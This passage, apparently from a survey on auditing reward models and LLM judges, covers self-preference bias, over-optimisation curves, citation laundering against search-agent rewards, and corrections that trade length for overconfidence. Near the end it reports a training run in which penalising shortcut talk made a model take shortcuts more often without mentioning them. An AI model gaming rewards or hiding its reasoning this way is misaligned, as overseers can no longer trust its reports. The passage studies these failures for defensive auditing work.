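The average correlations are small, but every reward model had at least one correlation of around 0.2 or more in absolute value. Squaring the correlations shows roughly how much of the variation in reward ranks is associated with style, which is about 1% on average and 14% for the correlation of 0.37. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is not the base model of any of them. So even if a rewriter is unrelated to the grader, its style may still affect the scores.

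These correlations may partly reflect quality as well as style, because answers typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may also be better. Scores on different prompts are also not strictly comparable, but the calculation pools them, so some of the correlation could come from the kinds of prompt on which that model's text stands out.

If the grader does prefer the rewriter's style, comparing an original answer with a single rewrite gives a biased result, because only one of the two is in that style. Double rewriting removes most of this bias. But lengthening an answer takes more new text than shortening it, so the longer version may contain more of the rewriter's style. Suppose the rewriter is GPT-4o, and a grader adds 0.2 points for text entirely in its style and proportionally less for a mixture. If GPT-4o wrote 80% of the longer version and 50% of the shorter one, style adds 0.06 points to the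 apparent effect of length. That is close to the 0.07 points that would double the odds of an attribute when β is 0.1.

Using rewriters from several developers, as Wang and colleagues did in their search, helps but cannot remove a preference for phrasing that all the rewriters share. Fein and colleagues' results do not show which commercial rewriters are safest, because their measure needs the probability a model gives to each token, which they could not get for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Those two companies made most of the rewriters in the audits described so far.

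### Judges that share the grader's faults

An audit that uses an LLM judge instead of people misses any fault the judge shares with the grader, such as a bias towards flattery. The judge may also be biased towards text that it or a related model wrote. For example, He et al. checked the quality of their edits on 50 pairs by having GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini rate them, but GPT-5-mini had also written the edits.

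#### Favouring their own answers

A judge that ranks its own answers first may simply write the best answers. To separate the two, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, kept the answer fixed and changed the judge. Eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen each answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. The measure of bias is

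average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the other judges also put its answers first overall, and its bias of 0.97 places was below the average.

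The names were already hidden, so hiding them does not fix the bias. Revealing them slightly reduced it, and removing the scoring criteria made little difference.

Ansari and colleagues had not finished checking the rankings against doctors' judgements, so their results show that judges disagree according to who wrote the answer, not which judge is right. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program can check. They measured how often each judge passed outputs that had failed a criterion, and compared the rate for its own outputs with the rate for those of unrelated models. On coding problems, eight of the 12 judges were significantly more lenient with their own outputs. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models, although 97% of its verdicts were right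 overall. On simple instructions such as avoiding commas, most judges also favoured their own outputs, but the effect was clear for only two.

Favouritism may not fully explain the coding results. A model that misinterprets a problem when writing code could easily misinterpret it again when grading that code. This is just as bad for an audit, because the judge would miss an error it is meant to catch.

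#### Favouring related models

The preference can extend to other models from the same developer. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four older open model families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. No judge saw its own answers, but judges still supported answers from their own family 6.7 percentage points more than other judges supported that family's answers, with a range of 3.4 to 8.4 points.

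Comparing a judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for the others' put Qwen's bias at 16 points and Yi's at about zero, but Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest. With the answers' family held fixed, both biases were 7.6 points.

Judges may prefer text from their own model family partly because it is familiar. They assigned such text about twice the probability per token that they assigned text from other families. Adding this probability to the statistical model reduced the family effect by 61%, though Awuni and colleagues do not claim that predictability caused the preference.

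Not every study finds this preference. *Play Favorites* (2025) found it in Claude and GPT judges but not in Llama or Mistral ones. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) used human scores to control for real differences in quality and found no significant preference in any of three model families. An auditor should therefore measure the preference in the judge being audited instead of applying a standard correction.

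A judge's preference for a rewriter's style mostly cancels if that rewriter wrote both versions of an answer, but not if the judge compares an original with a rewrite. Wang and colleagues' search compared originals with rewrites, and its judge and one of its rewriters were both Claude models. If the judge favoured that rewriter's phrasing, it would be less likely to penalise an attribute the rewriter had added, and the search could miss a bias.

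#### Agreement with people

The panel of judges matched the human verdict on 57.1% of the 266 pairs for which Awuni and colleagues' two annotators agreed. Always choosing the most common verdict would have scored 42.1%. The task was also hard for people. The annotators agreed on only 66.5% of the 400 pairs they labelled. Swapping the order of the two answers changed the judges' verdict in 55.4% of cases. Newer judges may do better, but an auditor needs to check this on the kind of pair the audit uses.

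Adding judges helps less than it seems to. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gave nine judges 1,000 items with known labels. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With k = 9 and φ = 0.39, this is 2.18. However many judges with the same correlation the auditor added, the total could never exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Pombal and colleagues also found that a panel with one judge from each of five families reduced self-preference without eliminating it.

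The best remedy is to collect human votes, including some on attributes that the judge hasn't flagged. Votes on flagged attributes alone can reveal the judge's false alarms but not the faults it shares with the grader, so some pairs should test attributes that both reward. Even these votes won't expose a fault that people share, such as a preference for answers that agree with them, unless the questions have known answers.

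### Prompts and answers unlike the real ones

Wang and colleagues used generated prompts because they found it hard to sort public chat data into coherent topics without toxic material. This gave them clean topics, but no real group of users had sent that mix of prompts. Their results for lists showed that the choice of prompts can determine whether an audit finds a preference.

Model-written answers can also be easier to grade than human ones. In Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RealMath-Eval*, four LLM judges marked 224 exam solutions by high-school students and 224 solutions to the same problems by language models imitating students. Experts marked both sets for comparison. The table shows how often each judge was wrong by two or more points:

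| Judge | Model-written solutions | Students' solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.8% | 28.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.4% | 48.7% |

A second human marker never differed from the first by that much on a sample of 50 students' solutions, so the students' work could be marked consistently.

The model-written solutions put the graders in roughly the right order, with only the top two swapped, but they make every grader look more accurate than it is on real students' work. Model-written test items may therefore be more useful for comparing graders than for estimating how often one will fail.

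Mao and colleagues found that the models' mistakes fell into a few predictable patterns and varied much less than the students' mistakes. Rewriting solutions to change their surface style did not close the gap, which suggests that telling a model to write like a student, or like a typical user, isn't enough. Other differences may contribute to the gap, such as converting handwriting to text or the proportion of solutions that were easy to mark.

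Synthetic items sometimes give results closer to those from natural ones. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) compared 13 models on 27 natural and 282 synthetic cases of conflicting information. The average scores for recognising the conflict were similar, at 0.360 and 0.322, and scores on a strict measure of following instructions were almost identical. But faithfulness was 0.827 on the natural cases and 0.684 on the synthetic ones. The same test set can be realistic for one measure and misleading for another. The similar scores are also weaker evidence than they appear, because the significance tests compared the 13 models' averages and do not account for chance in which natural cases the benchmark included.

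Edits can also be unrealistic. Suppose a policy's answers to how-to questions range from 80 to 250 words, and the rewriter produces a 600-word version. The score for that version is weak evidence of how the grader will treat the policy's answers at the start of training. The auditor can make edits of several sizes and report the effects within the policy's usual range separately from those beyond it. The larger edits are still worth keeping because training may later move the policy outside that range.

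### Edits made by a program

For some attributes, a program can make the edit without changing anything else. It can reorder options, insert triple spaces or replace "goblin" with a plainer noun. A model rewriting the text might also add detail, fix typos or change the style.

Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *HERALD*, used such edits to audit rewards for search agents, which are models that look up passages and cite them in their answers. The reward they audited was a formula combining answer quality, support from the cited passages, search costs and penalties for cheating. They took records of completed searches and made three kinds of edit:

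- deleting all the searches but keeping the answer and its citations;
- replacing a citation with one to a passage that doesn't exist;
- replacing a citation with one to a real passage that the agent never retrieved, which they call citation laundering.

The edited version should always score lower, so Liu and colleagues counted a failure whenever it scored at least as high as the original. On 593 questions, the first two edits caused no failures. Citation laundering caused failures on 4.30% of questions when the program used its first choice of replacement passage, and on 6.66% when it could pick the highest-scoring of up to eight.

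The reward already had a check for unretrieved citations, but it shared one penalty with six other checks, so failing it lowered the score by only about 0.08 points. Adding a separate penalty of 1.2 points eliminated all the observed failures. A larger set of penalties left failures on 3.37% of questions. One of the extra penalties applied to citations outside the benchmark's list of supporting passages, and swapping the citation could remove it. In one case, this restored 0.8 points to a cheating edit, putting it 0.41 points ahead instead of 0.39 behind. Tracing a failure to a single term like this would have been much harder if a model had done the rewriting.

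Exact edits can expose a real fault in a reward, but they don't show how often a policy will encounter that fault in training. Liu and colleagues also trained policies with the original and repaired rewards. Only 18 of 58,368 training records contained an unretrieved citation, so the new penalty had little opportunity to affect training, and the repaired reward did not make such citations less common.

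The method also needs an attribute that a program can define. No simple program can make an answer vaguer or more flattering without changing the rest of its meaning.

### What zero failures can prove

After the repair, Liu and colleagues found no failures on the 593 questions. If the true failure rate is p and the questions are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in n questions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability drops to 5%:

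(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With n = 593, p is 0.50%. If the true failure rate were any higher, 593 questions without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. But a true rate of 0.1% would produce no failures 55% of the time, so the result barely distinguishes that rate from zero.

For large n, the bound is roughly 3/n. An auditor who wants a bound of 0.1% needs 2,995 questions without a failure, and no finite number will bring it to zero. This matters because a fault that affects one answer in a thousand would appear about 1,000 times in a million answers sampled during training, which could then reinforce the fault.

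Liu and colleagues counted questions rather than their 800 records because some records shared a question. The bound applies only to the edits they tested and to questions like theirs. For the original reward, choosing replacement passages with a different search method and allowing 16 candidates raised the failure rate to 13.74%, about twice the earlier figure. The repaired reward had no failures under that attack either, but this result does not bound its failure rate under other attacks.

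### Finding suspects cheaply

Model-written examples are most useful for deciding which attributes to investigate. At the price Reber and colleagues paid to rewrite film reviews, double rewrites for 300 attributes, with 200 pairs each, would cost about $144. Three human votes on every pair would add up to 180,000 votes. If the rewrites narrow the list to ten attributes, three votes on each of 100 pairs per attribute would take only 3,000.

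Some faults found this way do carry over to ordinary answers. Fein and colleagues built their length probe entirely from model-written solutions to mathematics problems. When they used it to correct the DeBERTa reward model on RewardBench 2, which covers much more than mathematics, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. The probe had evidently captured something the model also used on other text. But for their tests on general chat prompts, they built new probes from the longest and shortest of 64 sampled answers to each prompt, because they found that the choice of examples affected how well the correction worked.

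To confirm a suspected attribute, the auditor should compare answers that the policy itself wrote to the same prompt, and ask people which they prefer. If the grader favours the attribute in these answers too and people don't, the case is strong. If the effect appears only in the rewritten pairs, the rewriter may have caused it, or another difference between the natural answers may be hiding it. Repeating the edit with a program, where a program can make it, or having a person write a few dozen pairs by hand would help distinguish these explanations.

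## Tests under optimisation, and what a fixed test set can prove

An auditor usually chooses the prompts and answers for a test before anyone trains a policy against the grader. Training then changes the policy's answers, so the grader scores answers that the fixed test set barely covers. The grader's mistakes on those answers affect what the policy learns next. To find these mistakes, the auditor has to optimise against the grader and examine the resulting answers.

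### How a 99% accurate grader can fail

Suppose a grader ranks answers perfectly, except that it reverses the order of the best tenth. Two answers picked at random both come from the best tenth only 1% of the time, so the grader is 99% accurate on random pairs. The table shows what happens when best-of-n uses this grader. It gives the average percentile of the chosen answer among all the policy's answers:

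| n | Percentile by the grader's ranking | Percentile by true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 91 | 90 |
| 30 | 97 | 93 |
| 100 | 99 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 99.9 | 90 |

As n increases, the chosen answer keeps improving by the grader's ranking, but its true quality peaks when n is about 25 and then falls towards the 90th percentile. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues more generally that a grader's accuracy among the best answers matters more for an optimised policy than its average error does.

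The damage is worse if the grader overrates something bad but rare. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a bad attribute that the grader scores above everything else. A test set of a few hundred answers will probably contain no example. A best-of-n search through 1,000 answers has a 63% chance of finding at least one, and if it does, it will select one.

### The curves of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

The standard experiment on this problem comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Measuring true quality at many levels of optimisation would have taken a huge number of human judgements, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers used 90% of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They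 then optimised policies against the proxy models and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. To describe the curves, the researchers measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by the square root of the KL divergence, d = √KL. For best-of-n, the divergence has a simple formula:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

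It grows slowly, from 0.6 for n = 4 to 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. The change in the gold score closely followed

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n;
- d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty weight. Roughly, α is how quickly optimisation improves true quality at the start, and β is how quickly that improvement wears off. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or n of about 150. By n = 60,000, about a third of the gain at the peak has been lost.

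Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. That is good evidence for the formula in their set-up, but the gold model is only another language model, and people might have noticed faults that it shared with the proxy model.

#### What the curves mean for an audit

A gap between the proxy and gold scores can come from simple noise. If a proxy's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution, the expected true quality of an answer with score s is

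average quality + (s − average score) · V_q / (V_q + V_noise)

where V_q and V_noise are the variances of the quality and the noise. With equal variances, half of every point gained is real. The gap widens as the score rises, but true quality never falls. An actual fall, which is what Gao and colleagues saw, therefore points to a worse fault than this kind of noise.

Some of their other results help with planning a test:

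- Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance.
- Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same KL divergence. A test on a small policy may therefore say something about a larger one.
- The KL penalty acted like stopping early. It did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though the researchers warn that this could depend on the training settings.
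- Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n to get the same improvement, so equal KL does not mean equal optimisation. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers compared them at the same proxy score.

They also found weak evidence that proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons were about equally robust, whatever their size. So a fixed test may be a fair guide to the robustness of graders built the same way, but it is less reliable for comparing graders built differently. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy.

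*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the curves to methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4. Correcting for length did not reduce the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

### Newer tests, including written criteria

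*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Its formula covers both the number of training comparisons, M, and the permitted KL divergence, K:

performance grows roughly as √min(ln M, K)

Allowing more divergence helps until K reaches the order of ln M, after which only more data helps. That limit rises slowly, as going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises √(ln M) by 12%. The formula leaves out constant factors, so a developer would have to fit it to a particular grader to know when to stop.

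Many developers now use an LLM judge with a rubric, a written list of criteria for each prompt. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge considers met. Spelling out the criteria does not prevent over-optimisation. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a cheap judge supplied the reward, and every 20 training steps a stronger judge from another model family also scored the policy's answers. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much, so it could not do all the grading. The stronger judge's score peaked and then fell while the cheap judge's score kept rising. On HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult health questions, the gap between the judges widened from 29% to as much as 44%. On the ResearchQA benchmark, the stronger judge's score dropped 22 points from its peak.

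A constant gap would be much weaker evidence, since one judge may be stricter than the other. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the training judge with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The panel counts a criterion as met only if all three agree. If each of them independently recognises a met criterion 95% of the time, the panel will recognise it only 86% of the time, so it will score even honest answers lower. An auditor should check whether the gap grows during training.

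The panel uses the same prompts, criteria and weights as the training judge, so any growing gap must come from how the judges apply the criteria. But the comparison cannot reveal a bad criterion. If the rubric rewards needless citations, the panel will reward them too.

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) avoids this by giving two judges a reference answer and no rubric. The policies trained with a rubric scored slightly higher than counterparts trained without one. One judge's average score was 0.648 against 0.637 in one setting, and 0.654 against 0.644 in another. This suggests that the training improved the answers, though comparing finished policies does not show whether the answers were even better earlier in training.

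### Removing one attribute from a grader

All these experiments optimise against a grader that stays the same. In practice, a developer who finds that a grader overvalues length will correct it and train again. Lamparth and colleagues ask what a fixed test can prove about such a correction.

They describe a grader's score as a weighted sum of attributes plus a remainder:

r = g₁φ₁ + g₂φ₂ + … + remainder

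Here φ₁ might be an answer's length and φ₂ how confident it sounds. Linear regression on the test set supplies the weights g. The standard correction subtracts the unwanted term:

r′ = r − g₁φ₁

If the auditor repeats the regression on the same test set, the correction guarantees that the weight on length will be exactly zero and the other weights will be unchanged. But the weights depend on the test set as well as the grader, as the simple estimates did for the film reviews.

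The policy then trains on r′. The exact solution for training with a KL penalty becomes

π′(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · e^(r′(x, y)/β)

which depends on the reference policy as well as the corrected score. Suppose that long answers from this policy also tend to be hedged. Taking away the reward for length then makes hedged answers rarer, even though the correction never mentioned hedging.

#### The possible outcomes

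Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by comparing a policy trained on r with one trained on r′. They look at the change in average true quality, ΔJ, and at the change Δⱼ in the average of every other attribute that is irrelevant to quality:

| | Other irrelevant attributes stay the same | At least one changes |
|---|---|---|
| True quality rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| True quality stays the same | No effect | Substitution, neutral |
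| True quality falls | Overcorrection | Substitution, harmful |

Contaminated success is easy to mistake for success because the policy has improved. But the policy has also learned a new behaviour, which may cause problems in the next round of training.

Overcorrection can occur because the developer subtracted too much or because the attribute carried useful information. To distinguish these causes, an auditor can apply a quarter, half and three quarters of the correction. If one of these improves quality, the full correction was too strong. If quality falls at every strength, the attribute probably carried useful information.

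### Why fixed test scores cannot separate the outcomes

The central theorem concerns four reference policies that face the same grader, correction and test set. Let q be the true quality of an answer, and let B be any score calculated from the distribution of (r, r′, q, φ₁, φ₂, …) on the test set. Lamparth and colleagues prove that, for any β above zero, there are cases in which

B₁ = B₂ = B₃ = B₄

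for every possible B, yet training on r′ leads to success from the first reference policy, contaminated success from the second, substitution from the third and overcorrection from the fourth. The result covers ranking accuracy, win rates, the correlation between score and length, and any combination of them. It holds even if the auditor knows the true quality of every test answer.

The construction uses three attributes, which can stand for length, confidence and accuracy. Only accuracy matters to true quality, but the grader adds up all three. Each reference policy writes answers whose attributes follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The policies differ only in how the attributes are correlated. With these distributions, training on any weighted sum of the attributes shifts their averages, and removing length from the sum changes the average of attribute j by

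−g₁ · Cov(φⱼ, φ₁) / β

With g₁ and β both set to 1, the following correlations produce the four outcomes:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in true quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

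In the third row, longer answers tend to be less confident and more accurate. Removing the reward for length makes the policy more confident and less accurate. The auditor's test set is the same in every row, so the auditor cannot distinguish the rows using anything calculated from it.

The theorem shows that fixed tests can mislead in this way, but not how often they do. It also relies on the test answers coming from somewhere other than the reference policy. In this simple example, an auditor who sampled answers from the reference policy would see the correlations and could work out what training would do.

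That is much harder with a real grader, because training may favour answers that the reference policy hardly ever writes. In principle, the auditor can weight each sampled answer by e^(r′/β) to imitate the trained policy. But if the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3β, a few answers will get nearly all the weight. A sample of 10,000 answers will then be about as informative as one answer from the trained policy.

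Tests that compare only rankings also miss changes in the scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as halving β. Removing an attribute usually changes the spread of the scores, so training with the corrected grader may move the policy more or less than before. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the spread before and after a correction.

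Their companion theorem shows that measuring the outputs of the two trained policies is enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since ΔJ and Δⱼ are differences between averages over those outputs. The theorem's practical value is in specifying that the auditor has to measure true quality and every irrelevant attribute on the list.

### A length penalty that made a policy overconfident

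Lamparth and colleagues then produced what they consider a harmful substitution in actual training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against the leading Skywork reward model, using the GRPO algorithm for 600 steps. The corrected reward was

r′ = r − λ · (number of tokens) / 100

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and four training runs at each setting. Answers became shorter, as intended, but other measurements changed too. The table compares the settings at either end:

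| | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with free-form answers | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The third row is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer comes with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 would be no better than chance. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called the correction a success.

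The runs without a penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy unchanged from the original model, so the penalty caused the changes. It is less certain that the policy swapped length for confidence. Shorter answers may leave less room to work out a fact, which would lower accuracy directly. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, since hedges take up words, and that reward models then treat the missing hedges as confidence. Fein and colleagues found that reward models give lower scores to hedged answers, which fits this suggestion, but the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

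The penalty was also severe. At λ = 8, cutting 34 tokens was worth 2.7 points, so a milder correction might have done less harm.

#### Predicting which attribute will move

Correlations in existing answers can suggest what to watch for. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers by eight models to Reddit posts where other users judged the poster to be in the wrong. After controlling for the model and the prompt, answers that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. A penalty on length might therefore encourage endorsement.

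In the training experiment, however, there was no statistically significant change in how often the policy gave in to users. The link with length also nearly disappeared when the researchers asked the models for a plain verdict on who was at fault. An auditor can use correlations to choose which attributes to track, but still has to track them.

### Published corrections under best-of-n

Best-of-n takes less compute to find such failures. Lamparth and colleagues used it to re-test two published length corrections on five reward models. The first, by Huang and colleagues, is a statistical correction that estimates how scores depend on length across a whole dataset. The second, by Fein and colleagues, uses a linear probe to remove length from a reward model's internal representation.

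On AlpacaEval, Huang and colleagues' correction reduced the usual measure of length bias, the average size of the correlation between score and length, from 0.316 to 0.037. That measure pools answers to different prompts, whereas best-of-n compares only answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four leading reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, all five models favoured longer answers after the correction, and the four leading models had a stronger length bias than before.

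For example, suppose a grader gives a 100-word answer 2 points and a 200-word answer to the same question 1 point. On another question, it gives a 300-word answer 2.5 points and a 400-word answer 1.5 points. The correlation between length and score over all four answers is zero, yet the shorter answer scores higher on both questions. Fein and colleagues also warn that a correction based on pooled answers may not carry over to best-of-n.

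The effect on quality was mixed. With Huang and colleagues' correction, length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval fell below the uncorrected level for two reward models and rose for two others. Accuracy on GSM8K dropped by 3.6 points for one reward model. The linear probe still improved results for four of the five reward models. Both corrections can help, but a near-zero pooled correlation is a poor guide to whether they will.

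#### The survey of 30 methods

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning, including the two above. None reported enough evidence to establish success as the researchers define it:

| Evidence | Works |
|---|---|
| True quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality of the optimised policy rose, but there was no full check on other attributes | 12 |
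| No measurement of how the policy's true quality changed | 13 |

The five methods include the linear probe, which some of the same researchers developed, because it lowered quality for one of the five reward models in the re-test. Many of the other 25 may have worked, but the published results don't show whether they removed a bias or replaced it. No work in the survey measured how confident the optimised policy sounded, which is the attribute that changed in the length-penalty experiment.

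### Google's penalty on discussing shortcuts

A penalty can also hide bad behaviour instead of removing it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, separate from any production model, that penalised the model for taking shortcuts, which are ways of earning the reward without doing the task properly. The penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning.

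During training, the model's use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61%, but features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A rough calculation shows how misleading the word count was. Suppose the number of shortcuts rose in line with the suspicious features, from 100 to 126. The shortcuts the model openly discussed would have fallen by only about 10%, from 89 to 80, while those it did not mention would have risen from 11 to 46. An auditor who tracked only the vocabulary would have thought that the problem had more than halved.

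In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in open discussion of shortcuts. The increase in shortcuts may have a different cause, since training can teach a model to take them even without the penalty.

### A practical test

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction with best-of-n or a short training run, on at least two reference policies from different model families. An auditor could do this as follows:

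1. List the attributes to track. Lamparth and colleagues suggest length, confidence and sycophancy as a minimum. Any attribute that a search has flagged in the grader belongs on the list too.
2. Choose a measure of true quality that had no part in training or correcting the grader, and decide how large a change in quality or in each attribute would matter.
3. Have each reference policy write 64 answers to every prompt, and score them with both the original and the corrected grader.
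4. For n = 1, 4, 16 and 64, find the answers that each grader would choose. Compare their quality and attributes.
5. If the corrected grader passes, train a policy against each version for a short time and make the same comparison at several points.

Best-of-n comes first because it needs no training and one set of answers serves for every n. If the auditor sorts N answers from the lowest score to the highest, the i-th is the best of a random n with probability

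C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With four answers and n = 2, the weights from the top down are 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 and 0. Averaging quality with these weights gives a steadier estimate than drawing random groups. It works best where checking quality is cheap, as it is for questions with known answers. Where people have to judge, they can look at only the chosen answers.

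The training run is still necessary because best-of-n can choose only among answers the reference policy already writes. Even at n = 64, the KL divergence from that policy is only 3.2. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning also reached a higher peak in true quality than best-of-n, so best-of-n only approximates what a training run would show.

#### What the test can miss

The test covers only the attributes on the list. If a correction replaces a preference for length with a preference for rhetorical questions, and nobody measures rhetorical questions, the correction will look like a success. Reading answers chosen by the original and corrected graders side by side, or asking a language model to describe how the answers differ, may reveal new attributes to add, but no list will be complete.

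Averages can also hide a change. If a policy becomes more confident when wrong and less confident when right, its average confidence may stay the same. An auditor measuring confidence should therefore check how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, as Lamparth and colleagues did.

A result applies only to the amount of optimisation tested. In the example of the 99% accurate grader, quality was still rising at n = 16, so an auditor who stopped there would have seen nothing wrong. Developers should keep measuring true quality during the real training run and stop if it starts to fall.

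The number of answers an auditor can generate limits how small a change the test can detect. Suppose the original and corrected graders lead to different results, one right and one wrong, on 20% of questions. Detecting a three-point change in accuracy with 80% power then takes about 1,750 questions. Sampling 64 answers per question from each of two reference policies requires 224,000 answers, before any training run.

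The test also depends on a trusted measure of quality. Where there are no known answers, that measure comes from LLM judges or people, who may share the grader's faults. If they reward the same attribute as the grader, the two scores will rise together and the test will not detect over-optimisation.
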